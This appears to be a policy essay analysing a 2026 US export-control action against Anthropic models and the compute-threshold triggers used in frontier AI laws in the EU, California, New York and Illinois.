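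The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, which a computer produces from a programmer's source code and can run, but which people can hardly read. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

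The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much cheaper than reverse engineering, and a copied model is useful at once. But the distillation argument is too broad. A person who asks a chatbot to check a contract isn't distilling the model, and a rule that counted her question as an export of the model would apply equally to every foreign user of every American chatbot. A rule against bulk questioning by rival laboratories would address the actual danger, but Lutnick's letter did not take that form.

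The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a better-fitting theory, which treats a model's answer as the export, rather than the model itself. Regulated "technology" includes information needed to develop other controlled items. If a model explained to a foreign user how to build one of those items, its provider would have exported that information, just as an engineer would by emailing the same explanation. The old rule transfers easily to this case, and it would have worked the same way for a much smaller model. But Lutnick imposed his requirement on the two models as a whole, and did not identify any controlled item that they helped to make.

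The case for treating a model's parameters as technology is much stronger, because anyone who holds them has the complete working model. Biden's Commerce Department had written a rule that placed certain parameters on the control list. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the department needed a control on frontier models but had already given up the closest one.

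Sanctions law wouldn't have been an easier route. It already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials," which might well include a chatbot's answers. Export law has a similar exception for software that is already widely available, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked it.

### The government's answers, and a lawsuit that ended early

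Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

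Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered questions at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place and that Kessler thought none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS doesn't necessarily involve them when it sends an "is informed" letter. He declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI.

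Kessler's point about interagency review seems right for an ordinary "is informed" letter. But Lutnick had also relied on the power over emerging technology, and Kessler's reported answer doesn't address the process that goes with that power, which the House members had asked about. The reference to CAISI doesn't help the government much either. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have had concerns that neither side has published, but it is difficult to tell from the public record what changed between 12 June and 30 June apart from one additional filter and some promises.

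A court might have forced fuller answers. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 Act and that the model's output was protected informational material. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have had to accept BIS's new reading of "release", and BIS's earlier opinions would have made that reading harder to defend.

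No judge ruled on the export order. Anthropic never sued over it. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access abroad, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, warned that any company building on American AI still faces the same threat of sudden disruption.

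The June letter is therefore a precedent for agency action, but it doesn't establish what a court will allow. Another dispute could easily end without a ruling. A developer whose product is offline loses money every day, so it will usually prefer a quick settlement to a slow lawsuit, and the settlement may make a customer's case moot. HSF Kramer advises companies in this position to consider negotiating first, which is sensible for each company but leaves the legal question open.

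### Voluntary review after June

OpenAI was the next developer to release a major model. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Officials gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. OpenAI had described the limited release as a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company had said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

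Meanwhile, agencies were writing the voluntary framework that the June order called for. The White House confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, and the next day representatives of more than ten companies came to read it. Most of what is known about that meeting comes from press reports, such as *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The framework covered only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Trump's advisers told the companies that they would not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the companies at the meeting would learn the details. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries shared the lead.

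A coalition of groups from left and right demanded in September that the framework be published, but it was still secret in October. That month Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked in Lawfare which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a company that follows it can still share its models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Start-ups can't plan releases around rules they can't read, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

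The White House also unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry on 29 September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for official approval although no law requires it. In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the June shutdown acts as an implicit threat to every later developer. The article, also by Conner, warned that a president could reward friends and punish enemies through secret decisions about who gets a model first. In June, after the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What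 Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly argued that the executive order created an involuntary approval system from the start, whatever the order's text promised.

Under Section 3(c), a developer can ignore the framework without breaking any rule. But S&P Global reports that Kessler pointed out at the July hearing that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer departs from the course set out in the order, and that the industry now knows this. The effect is close to that of a licensing requirement, and in some respects worse, because a licensing statute would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Ball and Frazier's voluntary scheme relied on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment, and the scheme that emerged also relies on their fear of another letter.

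Even cooperating with the government may not protect a developer. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch and, by its own account, had worked closely with officials as they developed the June order. It received the letter ten days after Trump signed that order.

Many of the critics don't object to the government having the power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against the models. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

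### How well did the old statute fit?

Export-control law let Commerce act in one afternoon, whereas EPA's reporting rule for nanomaterials took nine years. No new statute could have moved that fast, and the speed would have justified considerable legal awkwardness if Fable 5 had really been about to give a foreign intelligence service a powerful new weapon. But Commerce was fast partly because it skipped steps that make mistakes less likely, such as consulting other departments and giving the developer the evidence in writing.

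The letter's restrictions were both too broad and too narrow, because export law separates Americans from foreigners and the danger of a model that can hack doesn't depend on nationality. Under the letter's terms, a criminal in Ohio with US citizenship could have kept using Fable 5, while an engineer protecting the British power grid could not. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality next time, an identical letter wouldn't affect American users and so would do nothing to stop them from misusing the model.

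Export controls would not cover some models at all. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced the most serious finding in the Amazon report, and Commerce can't order a Chinese company to withdraw a model. Commerce would also struggle to restrict an open-weight model after publication, because of the exception for widely available software.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This fits Commerce's usual practice of approving named recipients for a sensitive item. Mythos 5 had a short list of known users who could be named in an annex to a letter, while Fable 5 was a mass-market service whose users couldn't be listed. The statute worked best where the model most resembled the machinery and chips that export officials normally deal with, and the general public bore most of the burden where it didn't.

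The letter came in response to a report about what Fable 5 could do once a user got past some of its safeguards. Officials didn't need to decide whether Fable 5 was the same technology as its predecessors, as the continuity argument would have them do, or know how much compute had gone into it. A compute figure couldn't have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they are the same model with different protections and customers.

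A trigger based on ability creates its own problem, because an agency must choose between two tests, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under the narrower test, the agency restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. The case against Fable 5 was weak on that test, if Anthropic is right that much older models could do the same. Under the broader test, the agency restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available, and nearly every frontier model qualifies. Hoefer takes the broader test more seriously than most critics do, because nobody can take back an ability after it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. He also expects agencies to drift towards it, because comparing a model with every other available tool takes far more expertise.

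Commerce has not announced which test it used. CAISI can measure what a model does with its safeguards removed, but the government has published no standard for which results lead to which restrictions. A developer can therefore run the same tests on its next model and still not know whether Commerce will send it a letter.

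## How do compute triggers work, and which models do they cover?

Compute triggers impose duties, such as publishing safety assessments or reporting accidents, on developers whose models pass a set amount of training computation. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A developer can usually work out before training starts how much computation its next model will need, but it can't know in advance whether the Commerce Department will object to the model.

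### Working out the total

For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP.

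Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter, and that ratio became a common rule of thumb. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N². Dividing a threshold by 120 and taking the square root gives the size of model that reaches it:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 290 billion | about 5.8 trillion |
| 10^26 | about 910 billion | about 18 trillion |

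A tenfold higher threshold therefore allows a model only about 3.2 times as large. Many developers train on more text than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies nearly 39 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have taken about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

These figures are for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N has to be the number in use. A mixture with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them per token needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 100 billion. Putting its full parameter count into the formula would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

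Compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP a second and that reach 30 per cent of that in pre-training. Together they perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about four days and 10^26 in about 39.

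Developers can do either calculation from their own records. Outsiders often lack the inputs, and in those cases Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably took. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they run before answering.

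| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's announcement |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and length of the run |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, from earlier Claude models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and public statements |

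Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether GPT-4.5 is above or below California's compute threshold. If the estimate of its training compute is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute to pre-train it as it used for GPT-4, as Toby Ord says, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^26.

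### Where the numbers came from

The first American trigger was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order had two definitions. The first was broad and covered general models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

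That definition left a lot to judgement, so the order required the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions for who had to report to the government. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 figure.

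California lawmakers had already borrowed the 10^26 FLOP threshold for SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They changed the definition of a covered model as the bill progressed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which would have included later models that reached the same ability with less compute.

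The final version dropped that clause and added a cost test, requiring a model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs. The cost test made no difference at the time, because 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million. But if computing became cheap enough that $100 million bought 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a model that took 2 × 10^26 would fall outside the law. The cost test kept the law from covering too many models as chips got cheaper, while the clause in the May version had addressed the risk of covering too few as methods improved.

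### The European presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model, exceptionally, doesn't pose a systemic risk, but has the burden of proving it.

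The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for this, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The American laws, by contrast, don't cover a developer that stays under 10^25 FLOP.

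A developer whose model is classified this way must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. A company is therefore covered from the day it starts a large enough training run, before it has a model to test.

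SB 53 adds a second threshold, based on revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small developer therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model at or before release, according to National Law Review. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before they train or release a model.

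New York ended up with nearly the same rule, but the version of its RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 was further from it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of that version, describes a test that required both 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs. A separate clause covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A developer had to comply if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

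Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the cost tests and the distillation clause and adopted California's two thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the revenue test narrows the group that has the heaviest duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

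Most of the duties match California's, but some are stricter. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement every two years that identifies the company and its main owners, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day. This looks a little like a licence, except that the state collects the information without deciding whether the model is safe enough.

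Throughout the New York law, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime by a model acting without real human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. So although compute determines who must comply, the duties are about what models can do.

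Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

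The most prominent bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, may drop compute as the test of who is covered. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its duties vary by the size of the developer. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Franklin said the bill ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. Congress has not passed the bill.

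### Which computation counts

A compute threshold means little until the law specifies which compute counts toward it, because training now has several stages and developers often build several models from one pre-training run.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What counts | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, rescinded | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Training, with no list of stages | Commerce Department |
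| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning before release | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Legislature |

California and New York add up the compute from every stage of a model's training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model even though neither stage alone passed the 10^26 threshold. A series of updates to an older model can also pass it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and OpenAI reportedly built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on it. A developer in that position would cross the threshold once its further training of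 the base model exceeded 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it never started a large new run.

The rules are less clear when one company builds on another's model. Say company A releases the parameters of a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and company B uses 2 × 10^25 to train it further. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it seems to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by how much compute that person "has used, or intends to use". Company A used too little, and so did company B if it counts only its own compute. On that reading, the law covers the model but neither company has to comply. A regulator could argue that B inherits A's total, and the wording also supports that view, since the definition of a frontier model includes the original run.

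In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Compute is harder to count for distilled models. The early New York text, on the New York State Senate site, defines distillation to include training on a larger model's output. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but that compute doesn't obviously belong in the smaller model's total. The early text avoided this problem with a separate $5 million cost test for distilled models, a twentieth of the cost threshold for ordinary models. Since the amendment, New York, like California, covers a distilled model only if its own compute total exceeds 10^26 operations.

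The AI Act comes closer, because a recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the training total. Suppose a developer has a large model write 5 trillion tokens and trains a smaller dense model with 200 billion parameters on them. The training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. If the large model uses 500 billion parameters, writing the text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or another 5 × 10^24. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the smaller model over the threshold. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model.

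None of these laws counts inference compute, so a developer that gets better results by running the same model for longer on each query adds nothing to the total.

### Who can change the number

Lawmakers can set a compute threshold in the statute or leave it to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that an agency can update a rule faster and knows the subject better, but that its rule is easier to challenge in court and generally can't override a definition in the statute. A legislature can also combine the two by setting an initial threshold and authorising an agency to revise it.

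The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a set period, normally three months. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. Parliament and the Council could also have changed the threshold themselves in 2026, when they amended much of the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the duties for high-risk systems and bans systems that make non-consensual intimate images, but it does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties attached to it.

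An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have similarly let the state's attorney general adjust the definition, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations, according to the Assembly Privacy Committee (2025). The Department of Technology must now review the three definitions every year and tell the legislature whether to change them. The compute threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes a new law.

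The statute also requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and to align with any federal definition as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed a law defining coverage by research spending, the department would have to consider recommending the same for California. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, ideally before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on verification as long as outside estimates are off by a factor of two. A company's revenue is usually much easier to check.

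The department took public comments until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need legislation later, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

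Another California agency, the Government Operations Agency, published recommendations in November 2026 that are separate from this review. It proposed independent safety testing throughout development, a power to order an emergency shutdown, limits on AI that designs its own successors, and baseline state standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards for all companies would make the compute line less important, since companies under it would also have duties. The proposals would take effect only if the legislature enacted them.

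Even when the compute threshold is fixed, officials have some choice about who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the question of which companies should be subject to such policies among California's initial decisions. Official guidance would help in the case of company A and company B.

In New York, the office that runs the RAISE Act may write rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting requirements. The Act doesn't expressly let the office change the 10^26 figure, but from January 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that can recommend amendments. If the office tried to change the figure by rule, a developer could argue that the legislature had put the number in the statute and kept it there.

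### How many models are over each line

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It named another 22 that might have, but the evidence for them was not good enough. The 33 include models from Aramco, Mistral, ByteDance and Huawei as well as the best-known American companies. Epoch AI could not directly estimate the compute for several of the 33, including the video generators Sora and Veo 2, so it included them based on their performance and their developers' resources.

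On the same list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first known model above that threshold. Epoch AI now lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest runs will use ten times as much in about 17 months.

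Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 10 notable models would pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Under slower and faster assumptions about investment, the 2027 figure ranged from about 10 to about 80. The paper concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. A long list of covered models could still be the right one, so these projections don't show whether 10^26 is a good threshold.

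These are projections from trends in the size of training runs, and developers' choices since then may have slowed growth in the number of models above the threshold. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it.

Epoch AI also differs from the state laws in counting a base model and everything built on it as one entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and the reasoning model R1 are listed together. The state laws require a developer to publish a new report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model, so one Epoch AI entry can correspond to several reports.

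The state laws can also exclude some models made by a company they cover. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but the release-report and incident-reporting requirements apply only to its frontier models. If its newest model was trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the company may release it without the report, even if it is more capable than the older model that brought the company under the law.

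## Do compute triggers pick out the models that matter?

A compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. How much that matters depends on what lawmakers expect the threshold to do.

Regulators who set a compute trigger might think that ability or danger changes at the threshold, so that models just above it can do things that models just below it can't. In that case the trigger has to pass a discontinuity test. Or they might only want an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The trigger then has to pass a sorting test, which means that most of the models that matter should fall above the threshold and most of the others below.

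A minimum driving age fails the discontinuity test but still sorts people well. Nobody becomes a safe driver overnight at 18, and a legislature could defend 17 just as easily. But the limit keeps ten-year-olds off the road, and a police officer can check a driver's age in seconds. Similarly, showing that 10^26 operations is an arbitrary threshold isn't enough to show that the compute trigger is useless.

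### Does anything change at 10^25 or 10^26?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had justified choosing either the American or the European threshold over a smaller or larger one. When she wrote, no model in use had passed the American threshold and only a handful had passed the European one. Lawmakers were therefore guarding against dangers that they expected from larger models but had not measured. The risks that researchers had already linked to size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, show up in models far below either threshold.

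The drafters of the European threshold probably wanted it to cover models as capable as the best then available, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), suggests. GPT-4's training compute, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, fits that explanation.

Evidence on sudden gains doesn't support these particular thresholds either. The jumps Wei and colleagues catalogued came at 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and at different sizes in different model families. The clearest recent jump, in writing exploits, came between two versions of the same model.

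President Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for biology models, 10^23 operations, which offers a small real-world check because developers crossed it quickly. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount, and the models above the threshold did not appear to pose clearly different risks from earlier ones. This was her judgment, not the result of a safety test, but nobody has produced better evidence that the threshold marked a change in risk.

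Compute triggers therefore fail the discontinuity test, and their main defenders hardly dispute this. Heim and Koessler (2024) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute is highly uncertain.

### The case for a rough filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, and developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks the cost of development, so the regulatory burden falls on companies that can afford it.

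They want the compute trigger to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm, and to make companies spend enough on finding out whether their models could. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, but should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches a similar view and calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It adds that courts could use compute under existing law as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm. Under Learned Hand's negligence formula, for example, a record-breaking training run would be a reason to estimate a higher probability of harm and to expect more careful testing.

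They also claim that a threshold can target a desired level of performance and the risk that goes with it. Using a threshold as a filter doesn't require so strong a claim, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their own warning that better algorithms may sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs.

The practical argument for a compute threshold is that it limits how many models need expensive tests. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first safety bill in 2024, he asked whether rules should depend on computation and cost or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered that officials can't know the risks without expensive tests, and that testing every new model would hurt start-ups most. Counts from 2025 show how much testing a threshold can save. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, about ten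 times the number it could identify above 10^25.

### How well the claimed advantages hold up

Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts a model's total performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any one of them. Regulators who worry about pathogens or attacks on power grids care about particular tasks, so a high compute total gives them a reason to examine a model but little idea of what they will find.

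Compute triggers give officials little advance notice. Developers plan large runs months ahead, but the design keeps changing. Erben and colleagues infer from the little that companies disclose that a developer typically knows a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts. There is no model to assess at that point, so officials learn little more than that a large model is coming.

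A developer can calculate compute from the model and its training text or from the hardware, and the two results should agree within a factor of about two. Officials could check both against a cloud company's records. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators a right to those records.

They also suggest looking for models that score unusually well for the compute their developers report. Epoch AI's test of its own version of this method gives reason for caution, because two of its seven published estimates fell on the wrong side of the European threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its test scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10^24, but its scores implied 2.0 × 10^25. An inspector using this method would have suspected both developers of hiding compute,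 even though both models were under the limit.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to get around, since a developer who cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. This holds when the model's design and training method stay the same. But as Ansari points out, developers can reach high capability while staying under the threshold.

Their advice on what to count is also out of date. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added around 1 per cent, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew. DeepSeek then used about a fifth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, and other developers later used far more. The EU, California and New York were right to count the later stages too.

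### What the critics add

Hooker's second argument is that compute triggers sort models poorly, because small models keep overtaking larger ones. This is a stronger objection than the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

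These comparisons use parameter counts, but the legal thresholds are in FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The smallest Llama 3 has 8 billion, but Meta trained it on so much more text that it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Ranking by compute puts the smaller, newer model first, which is probably the right order. All of these models are also well below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparisons are better evidence about model size in general than about mistakes at the legal thresholds.

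Her point about languages is harder to answer. A developer needs extra compute for each language a model covers, so a model that serves fifty languages can exceed the threshold without being better at any dangerous task than an English-only model below it. She also objects that a compute total does not reflect safety training. That matters less for a first filter, since the tests that follow can take safeguards into account.

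*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns will shrink the lead of very large models over smaller ones, so limits on total compute may not confine frontier capabilities to a few developers. Under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Compute triggers therefore gradually become less able to pick out the most capable models, although a small difference in loss can still correspond to a large difference in what two models can do.

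The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, objected to compute triggers on legal grounds. The AI Act began with flexible rules based on how people use a system, and lawmakers later added a separate regime based on compute. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that the compute-based regime may lock in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) wrote the underlying paper with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, though the companies bear no responsibility for its contents.

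### The Joint Research Centre studies

The most useful criticism comes from people who want to keep the trigger. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies that outside experts wrote while the Commission was preparing its guidelines for general-purpose models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. Lennart Heim is an author of the compute study and of both defences above, so the three papers are less independent than they look.

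Erben and colleagues concede much of the case against compute. They write that reasoning models, machine-written training data and frequent updates to existing models have weakened the link between pre-training compute and ability. They agree with Hooker that neither legal threshold has a clear scientific justification. They also admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

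They argue that regulators should use the compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and stop treating it as a measure of how dangerous a model is. They recommend reviewing the European threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. For smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, they would rely on the Commission's power to designate models individually. The EU has so far kept the threshold at 10^25.

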